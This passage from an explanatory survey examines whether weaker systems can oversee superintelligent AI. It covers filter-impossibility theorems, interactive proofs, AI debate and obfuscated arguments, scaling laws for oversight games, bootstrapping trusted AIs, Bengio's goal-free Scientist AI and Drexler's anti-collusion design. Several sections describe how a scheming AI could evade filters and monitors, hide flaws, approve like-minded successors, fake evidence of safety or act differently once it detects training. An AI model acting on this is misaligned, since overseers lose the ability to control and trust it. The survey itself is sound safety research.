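The proof uses logical formulas. "It is raining or it is not raining" is a tautology because it is true whatever the weather. A formula built from *n* simple statements has 2^*n* combinations of true and false, so 10 statements give 1,024 combinations and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A formula can be refuted quickly by showing one combination that makes it false, but nobody knows a fast method for confirming every tautology. A problem is coNP-complete if it has this kind of quick refutation and is at least as hard as every other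 problem that does.

Yao turns any formula built from true-or-false variables into a policy. Each input assigns true or false to every variable, and the policy produces a harmful output whenever the assignment makes the formula false. The policy is safe exactly when the formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true under every assignment. A fast checker that worked for all policies could therefore also quickly check whether any formula is a tautology, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method can do this.

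This is worst-case hardness, which means that no method is fast on every policy if the common belief is right. Many individual policies are easy to check, just as the sentence about rain is obviously true even with 300 further statements joined to it by "or".

Yao argues that the worst case is the right one to consider for advanced AI, because a misaligned AI would look for rare inputs that let it cause harm. This is a good reason to require that a given policy be safe on every input. But the theorem is about the worst case over policies. It shows that some policies are hard to check, which matters only if the policy that people need to check is one of them. Builders can choose a policy that is easy to check, for example by adding a final step that replaces every output not on an approved list. The worst case over policies becomes relevant again if the AI writes its own successor and makes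 it difficult to check, but the builders could then refuse to run it.

The paper also claims that the problem remains hard when people tolerate a small error rate. The theorem covers only tolerances below the smallest nonzero error rate a policy can have. If inputs are 100 bits long and equally likely, that rate is one in 2^100, or roughly 8 in 10^31. Yao's target for high-stakes systems, one error in a billion, is far less strict, so the theorem does not cover it, although the paper places it inside the intractable region.

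If the inputs were random, three billion tests without a failure would give about 95 per cent confidence that the target had been met. But this would give little protection against an AI or an attacker that chose the inputs. Yao also points out that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second would reach its billionth decision in under 12 days, so one error in a billion may be too many if each error is catastrophic.

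*The Alignment Trap* is a single-author preprint, and machine verification of its main proofs was still in progress when it appeared. It also claims that safe policies have "measure zero", meaning that a randomly chosen policy has zero probability of being safe. In its own simulation, however, about 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372 per cent) met the safety threshold. Although the simulated policies were simpler than those in the theorem, this result does not support the claim.

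### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI can have all three of the properties in their title. Their definitions are strict:

- **Accurate** means that the AI never gives a false answer, although it may reply "don't know".
- **Trusted** means that some group of people assume the AI is accurate.
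- **Human-level** means that the AI has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The simplest version of the proof resembles the story of Contrary. It uses a program that runs the AI on the program's own code. The program loops forever if the AI reports that it always stops, and stops if the AI gives any other reply, including "don't know". An accurate AI cannot report that the program always stops, because the report would be false, so it must give some other reply, and the program stops. People who trust the AI to be accurate can therefore prove that the program stops, but the AI can never give that answer.

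Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to programs that might enter a harmful state, provided the AI always finishes and does not enter such a state while checking. They also prove a version for AIs that give probabilities, which only have to be within 0.25 of the truth. Retraining the AI to solve the program it fails on does not remove the limit, because someone can write a new program based on the retrained AI.

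An earlier version of the paper used "safe" instead of "accurate" in its title. The newer word is better, because an AI that never makes a false claim can still do a lot of damage. The theorem is about what an AI can correctly report, not whether people can contain it. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that it is a worst-case result and that an accurate, trusted AI could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They thank anonymous reviewers but name no journal or conference.

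If the AI is a guard that checks programs, the theorem means that it will fail to clear at least one harmless program. That is a small loss for a guard that already refuses whatever it cannot prove safe. The proof also bears on the matching claim, because the people in it can settle a question that the AI cannot, even if they are no more capable in general. They can do this because they reason about the AI from outside. Their advantage depends on the AI being accurate, since otherwise their proof does not establish that the program stops.

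### Types of impossibility

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility results into five types by what makes the task impossible. Their survey predates the 2025 and 2026 papers, but its categories fit them too.

| Type | What makes the task impossible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A finite method cannot settle every case in an infinite range | Alfonseca and colleagues on harmful programs; Panigrahy and Sharan on accurate AI |
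| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same observations | Ashby's law of requisite variety |
| Induction | Limited experience fits many possible explanations | Yampolskiy on unpredictability |
| Trade-off | Several desirable properties cannot all be at their best together | Arrow's theorem on voting systems |
| Intractability | The answer exists but takes too much time or memory to find | Yao on checking policies |

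The type of limit affects what could help a defender. Faster computers can make some intractable problems manageable, at least for small cases, but they do not help with a deductive limit. More data can help with induction but not with indistinguishability, because the data lack the information needed to tell the possible causes apart.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that deductive results "deny 100%-guarantees for security". That is correct for a method that must give the right answer about every possible system, but too strong as a claim about all guarantees, because a proof about one system under stated assumptions doesn't have to cover every other system.

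The survey also describes a weakness in Yampolskiy's separate proof that AI is uncontrollable. The proof relies on self-contradictory commands, such as an order to disobey, which an AI that takes every order literally can neither follow nor refuse consistently. According to the survey, the same proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human, and even to a person's control over themselves. It therefore applies equally to a superintelligence and to a person in prison, so it does not show that a superintelligence cannot be contained.

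## Can a weaker system check a stronger one?

The undecidability theorems rule out a checker that is right about every program, even one with unlimited time. A real checker needs to judge only one AI, but it has limited time and may not understand what the AI is doing. Theorems about this situation can seem to contradict each other, because some show that a weak filter fails against a stronger model while others show that a weak verifier can catch a liar of unlimited ability.

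### What a filter can miss

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves the strongest negative results. It considers a powerful, untrusted language model with a filter on either side. The input filter passes or blocks each prompt (the text a user sends). The output filter releases or blocks the model's answer, based on both the prompt and the answer. The filters' designers can test the model as much as they like beforehand, but the filters have no access to its internals.

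Their Theorem 1 shows that, for some models, no input filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The theorem covers only filters that let almost all harmless prompts through.

This impossibility is stronger than that of the halting problem. Every halting checker fails on some program, but another checker may handle that program correctly. In Theorem 1, a single model defeats every fast filter, including filters that people design after experimenting with the model.

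Theorem 4 is about output filters, which see the answer as well as the prompt. Ball and colleagues also let these filters run for longer than the model itself. They prove that for every model there is a second model, about as fast, whose outputs are harmful by some measure but cannot be distinguished from the first model's outputs by any efficient filter. A filter is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

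Both theorems assume that certain puzzles take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working at once. Nobody has proved this, but it is a standard type of assumption in cryptography. Theorem 1 also assumes that there are a great many possible harmless prompts. It does not apply if users can only choose from ten fixed questions, because a filter can compare each prompt with the list.

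Ball and colleagues built the models in their proofs to make the theorems work, and they concede that the models' behaviour may be "contrived". The theorems prove that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training would produce one. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016 thieves stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a type of flaw that had seemed only theoretical. This reply is stronger for a superintelligence than for today's models, because a superintelligence that wanted to get harmful outputs past a filter might make itself behave like the models in the proofs.

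Two further results show the limits of some obvious fixes. Input filters given much more time still fail if the model cooperates with the attacker. Filters that can rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it also fail against some models, provided that a certain kind of watermark (a hidden mark in a model's text) can survive the rewriting.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals cannot ensure safety. This goes further than the theorems, which show that no such filter works for certain models. A filter may still work for the model that people actually have.

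Theorem 4 also depends heavily on the measure of harm, which can be chosen in the proof to suit the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that any program that could compute this measure would itself be a filter. Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They worry about outputs such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. Theorem 4 might limit a filter that has to judge business plans, but it doesn't limit one that checks whether a number lies between 0 and 1.

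### Checking an answer can be easier than finding it

The number 1,022,117 is the product of two primes. Someone who divides it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, will find them on the 169th attempt. But if somebody else suggests 1,009 and 1,013, a single multiplication confirms the answer.

The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on this difficulty.

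A checker can test proposed factors of a number by multiplying them, no matter who suggested them. A superintelligence may be far better at finding the factors, but it cannot make the wrong pair multiply to the right number. The checker doesn't need to know how the AI found its answer or why it offered it.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are not in P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a weak checker can reliably use a much stronger solver's work on some problems.

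Unfortunately, safety often seems to be the wrong kind of claim to check this way. As in Yao's result about checking policies, a single input that makes an AI act harmfully proves that it is unsafe, but there may be no comparably short evidence that it is safe. An untrusted AI would have good reason to hide any such input, and even a harmless one might have no short evidence of its safety to offer.

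### Interactive proofs

A verifier can sometimes get round this problem by asking questions that the other side cannot predict. Suppose Victor is colour-blind, and Paula claims that two balls that look identical to him are different colours. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them.

If the colours are different, she will be right every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, with a 50 per cent chance of being right each time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

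Victor gets good evidence for something he cannot see. The limit on Paula's chance of deceiving him is the same whether she is a child or a superintelligence, because if the balls are identical, she has nothing to reason from. This probability bound comes from the coin tosses, not from past records like the estimate for a dyke. Victor must keep the result of each toss secret, and a mirror behind him would be a side channel.

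An interactive proof is a general version of this procedure. A prover of unlimited ability tries to convince a verifier with limited computing time that a statement is true. If the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier. If it is false, any prover has at most a tiny chance of succeeding, which the verifier can reduce by asking more questions. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent interactive proofs in the 1980s, also helped prove the filter theorems.

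By 1990 mathematicians had proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. One such problem is whether a policy is safe on every input, provided that a computer can quickly check whether any one output is harmful. So a weak verifier can, in principle, check a claim of safety that has no known short proof.

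In practice, an honest prover may also need an astronomical amount of time. Even a superintelligence would have limited computing power, so it might be unable to prove a true statement about its own safety. The verifier also needs a statement more precise than "nobody will come to harm", such as "the output is never greater than 1".

### Debate between AIs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a less formal procedure for questions that people cannot state mathematically. Two AIs answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal is mainly a way to train AIs to be honest, so the debates can stop after training.

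Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues think experiments must settle whether this is so, but they give examples in which it is true. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims to know how many primes there are below 2^60 (about a billion billion), far too many numbers for the judge to check. Alice must also say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and the other debater, Bob, points it out. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way. After 60 divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

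The judge has done some addition and tested one number. The full argument has about a billion billion parts, but the debate follows only the path where the two sides disagree. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, such debates can settle any problem in PSPACE, even though the judge has time only for quick calculations. They describe this as an analogy, because human judges make mistakes and real AIs do not play perfectly.

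In a small experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from only a few of its pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. The debaters could not lie about the pixels they showed, an advantage that a judge of ordinary arguments does not have.

The judge may need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study debates in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob either accepts it or points to one wrong step. The judge checks only that step. If the calculation has *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits (ones and zeros). For about a billion steps, that is 33 bits, of which 30 identify the step and three give its result and two inputs.

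This result offers an answer to the worry that a weak overseer could never read everything a superintelligence writes. But the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited ability, so Bob always finds any mistake in Alice's calculation.

### Mistakes that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests of debate with human judges and debaters. They reported that a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. An honest opponent may then know that the argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, and they had no solution.

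For example, suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime but does not reveal a factor. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to show which one, he would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

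In this example, Bob could show the judge the quick test. The problem is more serious when there is no such test, as may happen with a long argument about whether a new drug or software is safe.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest side needs only a practical amount of computing, even if the liar can use exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large computer program, they would have to explain every part of the code in advance. People use debate largely to avoid that work.

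The later paper *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob gives each one a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains only if she is right about the direction, and she gains more the further off he is.

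Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she uses the same trick on the next level of the argument, he will be off by about 1 point, so she gains almost nothing from an error she cannot find herself.

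The method's drawback is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting many of their parts. The theorem therefore guarantees success for an honest Alice only if her argument is "stable", meaning that small doubts about its parts do not add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, serious flaws in a sixth of all the studies would still leave a majority in its favour. An argument with a thousand steps that must all be right is much less stable. Even if each step has only a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, it could be certain that one of the steps is wrong.

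An honest Alice may therefore lose when her argument is correct but unstable, while a dishonest Alice still cannot expect to win. Guardrail designers face the same trade-off, and the method is like a guardrail that refuses some harmless work to avoid missing dangers.

An early version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are now co-authors of the paper. The corrected version dates from July 2026.

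Even the corrected theorem only limits how often Alice is wrong across a whole range of questions. If training works as the theory assumes, and she has stable arguments that she can answer questions about, the share of wrong answers stays below a chosen limit, such as 5 per cent. This falls short of the guarantee people would want against a superintelligence, because she might still be wrong about the question that matters most. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists four things that developers would have to show before relying on this approach. The AI must have become good at debate, and being good at debate must make it mostly honest. It must stay about as honest when people use it, and the setting must be able to tolerate some errors. The last condition fails wherever a single error could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

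These theorems weaken the matching claim without refuting it. The judge can be much less capable than the AI, but debate still needs a second AI about as capable as the first. In the prover-estimator theorem, Bob can use Alice's own abilities and has somewhat more computing time than she does. People also have to be able to rely on the second AI to oppose the first rather than collude with it.

### How well real judges do

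Victor cannot be persuaded that Paula guessed correctly when she did not, but a person who reads an argument is easier to influence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read an AI debate about a detective story and choose the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric designed to exploit a known bias in human judgment. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The study included only debates in which the rhetoric changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt at manipulation might have less effect. But a superintelligence could presumably find much more persuasive rhetoric.

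Debate can still help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave people pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, one true and one false. They arranged for about half the participants to start with the wrong general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 raised participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for one of the statements. Combining several people's weighted votes raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

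These are real gains, but random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The results support using debate to reduce risk, but they are far from a guarantee of safety.

Weaker AI judges gave mixed results in the same experiments. Without any attempt to give the judges a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

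Another experiment suggests why the results vary so much. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and a second AI criticise it. A weaker AI then judged whether the solution was correct. Criticism helped the judge in three of the five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them; neither was true in the other two.

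In those experiments, one independent criticism gave most of the benefit, and further exchanges added nothing measurable. Longer debates may matter more in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models on an AI judge's verdicts and found that a third turn of debate helped when the judge was weak but not when it was stronger. Training with three turns and the weak judge produced a model nearly as accurate as training with two turns and the stronger judge.

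In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could point to something specific, such as an input on which the program failed, and the judge could check that input without solving the original problem. This advantage disappeared when the judge treated the criticism as just another opinion.

### What happens as the capability gap grows

Most experiments compare a few particular models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes with the capability gap. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If an attacker's rating is higher than a guard's by *D* points, the guard's chance of winning is

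1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

A guard 400 points behind should win one game in 11, and a guard 800 points behind should win one in 101.

Engels and colleagues rated each model separately as a guard and as an attacker in each game, then compared these ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better. If one model's general rating is 400 points higher than another's, people would prefer its answer about ten times out of 11.

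General ability does not always help. In a simple game that Engels and colleagues used as a test, two players take turns to raise a count by between one and four, and the player who says "21" wins. The player who goes first can always win by ending each turn on 1, 6, 11, 16 and finally 21. Once a model has discovered this, more intelligence doesn't help it, and even a superintelligence would lose to it if it went second. Engels and colleagues expect three stages in any game. Below some level of ability, a model is too weak to play properly. Then its results improve with its ability, until it plays so well that further ability makes no difference.

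All four of their oversight games are more complex than counting to 21. They used the results to estimate how likely nested oversight is to succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed for the whole chain to work. The estimates in the last column are for a general gap of 400 points between the first guard and the final AI.

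| Game | What the guard has to do | What greater general ability does | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the killer hidden among them | Helps both sides, but the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | Helps the judge, but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector must notice a flaw that another AI hid in a program | Helps both sides, but the attacker more | 10.0% |
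| Wargames | A monitor must stop a fictional AI from escaping | Helps the monitor, but hardly the AI | 9.4% |

None of the four figures gives much reason for confidence. The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The rates fall further as the gap widens, though the rate for debate levels off at about 50 per cent.

In three of the games, the guards gained more from general ability than the attackers did, so designers may be able to choose forms of oversight that favour the guard. In some versions of the model, dividing the gap in ability into several smaller steps turned a probable defeat for the guard into a probable victory. But extra steps did not help where the attacker had the advantage against a guard of equal general ability.

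The estimates come from fitting lines to the results of single games and extending those lines, so nobody has observed a chain of AIs overseeing one another at these rates. The attackers were ordinary models told to play a part, and in Wargames another AI decided whether the escape had succeeded. Many of the flaws in Backdoor Code would have been obvious to a person. Stronger attackers did better there mainly because they were more likely to write code that worked, rather than because they hid the flaws better. Later papers cite these results, but nobody seems to have independently replicated the estimates.

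The risk also builds up over time, because oversight has to succeed repeatedly. Even if the chance of success each time were 90 per cent, far higher than any of these estimates, the chance of seven successes in a row would be less than half.

### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

The verifier in an interactive proof and the filter in Ball and colleagues' theorems are both weak, and neither can inspect the inside of the stronger system, but they differ in what they can require of it.

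| | Output filter in Theorem 4 | Verifier in an interactive proof | Judge in a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it has to decide | Whether an output is harmful | Whether a precise statement is true | Which debater is right |
| Evidence it receives | The prompt and the output | Answers to questions that the prover cannot predict | Arguments that an opponent has attacked |
| What it does without good evidence | Lets the output through if it looks harmless | Rejects the statement | Rules against the debater who needs the evidence |
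| What the theory assumes about ability | It cannot break the cryptography | It can do quick calculations and keep its coin tosses secret | It can judge a small final question, and the debaters are closely matched |

A verifier can require the AI to support its claims and reject any that it fails to support, whereas a filter has to find the harm itself. Builders who want to use a weak checker should therefore require evidence from the AI wherever they can, instead of searching its output for signs of danger. Proofs about an AI's actions, discussed later, apply the same principle.

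Requiring evidence works only if harm is defined precisely and in a way that lets a harmless AI produce evidence and a weak checker test it. The measure of harm in Theorem 4 is a precise mathematical function, but no filter can compute it in the time available. An honest AI might be equally unable to show that its output was harmless by that measure, and a verifier that required evidence would then have to reject everything.

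A guarantee must cover the harms that people care about, but for many of the outcomes they fear most, such as the slow manipulation of a government, nobody has a definition that does this. Debate is an attempt to do without such a definition by relying on human judgment, which rhetoric can exploit.

Access to the AI's internals could help where the AI offers no evidence or where nobody knows what evidence to ask for. The theorems of Ball and colleagues do not cover a checker that can read and understand the model's workings. But researchers can interpret only a small part of what happens inside current models, even when they have a copy of a model's billions of numerical settings. Many developers instead monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which is easier to read but may not reflect everything the model does. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled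 for its new Astra model* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models.

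## Can other AI systems serve as the guard?

People who use another AI to watch a superintelligence must also be able to trust that AI. Ball and colleagues point out that a filter as powerful as the model it screens would itself need aligning. A third AI could check the guard, but people would then need a reason to trust the third AI, and so on without end.

Adding more guards doesn't obviously help. Ten superintelligent guards might easily stop one rogue AI, but if they acted together they could also overpower the people they work for.

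Researchers have proposed several ways to end this regress. People could start with an AI too weak to need a guard and work upwards. They could build a guard with no goals, and therefore no motive to betray them. Or they could have many different systems watch one another, under conditions that make collusion unlikely.

### Working up from weaker systems

Carlsmith calls AI labour "trusted" if people can assume that the AI is not scheming against their safety measures. His examples include very weak systems such as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A second copy of the AI being guarded is a typical example of untrusted labour.

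Bootstrapping uses trusted systems to produce stronger trusted systems. In outline, it has four steps:

1. People choose an AI that they are confident is too weak to deceive them.
2. They use many copies of it to help build and check a slightly stronger AI.
3. If the stronger AI passes, they treat it as trusted and let it join the checkers.
4. They repeat the process until the trusted systems, working together, can oversee a superintelligence.

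The capability gap at each step is small, and the checkers can be numerous and fast. Carlsmith expects AI labour to be much cheaper and faster than human labour, so with enough computing power the checkers could examine far more of an AI's actions than people could.

The danger arises at the third step. If the checkers pass an AI that is secretly scheming, it becomes one of the checkers. It can approve a successor that shares its aims, or hide the evidence against one. An honest mistake is less serious because later, more capable checkers may find it. Deception may get harder to find with each step because the deceivers also become more capable.

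People's reasons for trust also have to change as AI systems become more capable. They can trust GPT-4 not to outwit them because it is unable to. Sooner or later they will reach a system that could outwit them, and they will need evidence that it would not. Weaker checkers will have to gather that evidence, and the system may be clever enough to fake it. Carlsmith therefore thinks that people need a mature science of giving AIs safe motives well before they build a superintelligence. If he is right, bootstrapping cannot replace alignment, because its later steps depend on alignment.

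It could still be very useful at the earlier steps. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AIs are too weak to overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken, but strong enough to speed up safety research dramatically. He considers this one of the most promising paths. But an AI's abilities may be uneven. A system that seems roughly human overall might be superhuman at hacking, and its checkers could miss a plan that relied on that skill.

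The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worries that companies will skip the first step. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he called using untrusted AI systems to design the next generation the "most crazy, dangerous bet" and asked companies not to do it. Wiblin replied that companies would most likely have the AI monitor itself and be reassured when it reported no problems. A scheming AI would also report no problems, so such a report would be poor evidence of safety.

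### A guard without goals

Bengio's own proposal is to remove the guard's motive for scheming. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events without trying to cause them. They argue that agency depends on intelligence, goals and the ability to act. A Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have as little as possible in the way of goals or ability to act. Weather forecasting software, for example, can predict a storm without having any goal for the weather.

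To use the Scientist AI as a guard, people would connect it to an AI agent that does have goals. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Scientist AI's central part, the Predictor, estimates how likely the patch is to cause specified harms. Ordinary software then blocks the patch if an estimate exceeds the limit people have set for acceptable risk.

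Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a precise rule for the case in which the proposed action is to release one of the Predictor's own answers. The guard withholds the answer if

log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ α.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Suppose the designers set the threshold α so that the guard withholds any answer that would at least double the odds of harm. An answer that raised the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would multiply the odds by about ten, so the guard would withhold it.

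An answer that multiplied the odds by 1.5 would be under the limit, but ten such answers could multiply them by about 58. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the total risk from everything the system releases. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be false if people urgently need the answer.

### Why the guard might be honest

Developers train today's language models to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people rate highly. Bengio thinks both stages can give a model goals that nobody intended, such as preserving itself or pleasing its users. The Scientist AI design changes this training in two main ways.

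One change is to convert the training data. If a web page contains the sentence "the earth is flat", the converted data would record that somebody wrote it, and the Predictor would have to estimate separately whether it is true. The Predictor can then learn that people lie, boast and scheme without learning to do so itself. Bengio and colleagues specify what this conversion must achieve but do not provide a finished method.

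The other change is that training feedback never rewards the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. It may predict that an answer would cause a bank run, but training gives it no reason to favour or avoid that outcome.

These changes remove some known sources of unwanted goals, but a dangerous Predictor might still arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the risk of a specified harm above the total limit. They prove that

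probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

When possible Predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training begins. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

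Nobody has measured either number for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, which is very unlikely by chance, and that *C* is small because training does not reward such a pattern. The argument about *C* is weaker, because a capable Predictor might develop goals as a by-product of learning to predict well, in which case training would favour dangerous Predictors. Bengio and colleagues reply that hidden goals would have to show up either in the system's stated explanations or in a pattern of errors that training penalises, but they concede that the system could hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

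### Honest guards can still be wrong

The proof covers only harm from the Predictor's own hidden goals. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse by people, or questions an attacker designs to mislead the Predictor. All three matter for a guard, and the last matters most when the guarded AI is a superintelligence.

Even if an honest guard misjudged only one action in a million, a superintelligent agent could search for such an action and propose it, and the guard would let it through. The Predictor's estimates are also limited by its evidence, so it could honestly give a low probability of harm to an attack that relied on science nobody had yet discovered.

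Using a guard without goals therefore does more to address whether the guard can be trusted than whether it is capable enough. Ball and colleagues note that Bengio himself accepts, in his 2025 proposal, that the guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. They ask why anyone would use the untrusted AI at all if an equally capable and trustworthy one is available at a similar cost.

One reply is that the Predictor answers questions, whereas companies want agents that carry out tasks. Bengio and colleagues also present the guard as a pragmatic measure in case society builds dangerous agents anyway, so someone can support the guard without thinking those agents are a good idea.

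Bengio largely accepts this point for the longer term. He told Wiblin that the next step after the guardrail is to build an agent from the Predictor. A program could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while keeping to a safety goal, and then choose an action based on those estimates. This trusted agent could replace the untrusted one. Bengio believes that similar mathematics can guarantee its safety, but the 2026 proof does not cover agents built on the Predictor. Using the Predictor to choose actions also creates a risk of misuse, because somebody could ask it how to achieve a harmful goal and follow its advice step by step.

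Ball and colleagues also object that their theorem on output filters applies to a Scientist AI. If no efficient program can tell certain harmful outputs from harmless ones, an honest program can't either. But an honest guard could account for its uncertainty. Suppose it has correctly estimated that one in a hundred outputs of a certain kind is harmful but can't tell which. It should then give each a 1 per cent probability of harm, and a strict threshold would block them all, including 99 harmless outputs for every harmful one. This reply works only if the guard can estimate roughly how common the harm is, and Ball and colleagues suggest that sometimes the only way to find out whether an action is harmful is to carry it out.

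### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. It had about 40 staff in July 2026, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models, and it had not decided what its eventual product would be.

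By late 2026 LawZero had published much theory but no test of a Scientist AI guarding an agent. LawZero's research page describes one experiment on existing models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts). The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one of several sentences, then asked it which sentence it had been reading at the time. The models easily learned to identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one of these disturbances during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model might be able to tell that it is being trained. If so, a guard could behave well in training and differently afterwards. That possibility is a reason to want a guard without goals, but it also makes it harder to confirm that developers have built one.

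In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany, which makes money less of an obstacle. But according to Wiblin, training a Scientist AI from scratch on the scale of the leading models would cost billions, and critics worry that it will arrive too late to matter. Bengio replies that a Scientist AI can reuse most existing data and training techniques, and that the stakes justify trying even without a guarantee of success. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

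### Many systems with different jobs

In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), Eric Drexler, an early advocate of confinement, disputes the assumption that superintelligent systems would naturally act together. People could divide a large task among many systems with narrow jobs. One might propose a design, several might look for flaws in it, and others might predict its side effects.

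To deceive people, these systems would have to agree on the same deception and keep to it, and any one of them could expose the rest by doing its job. Drexler argues that such collusion gets harder as the systems become more numerous and varied, and as people limit what the systems can remember and tell one another. On this view, people can use systems they would not trust individually. But to stop the others, a system must report them to someone who is listening, not just refuse to take part.

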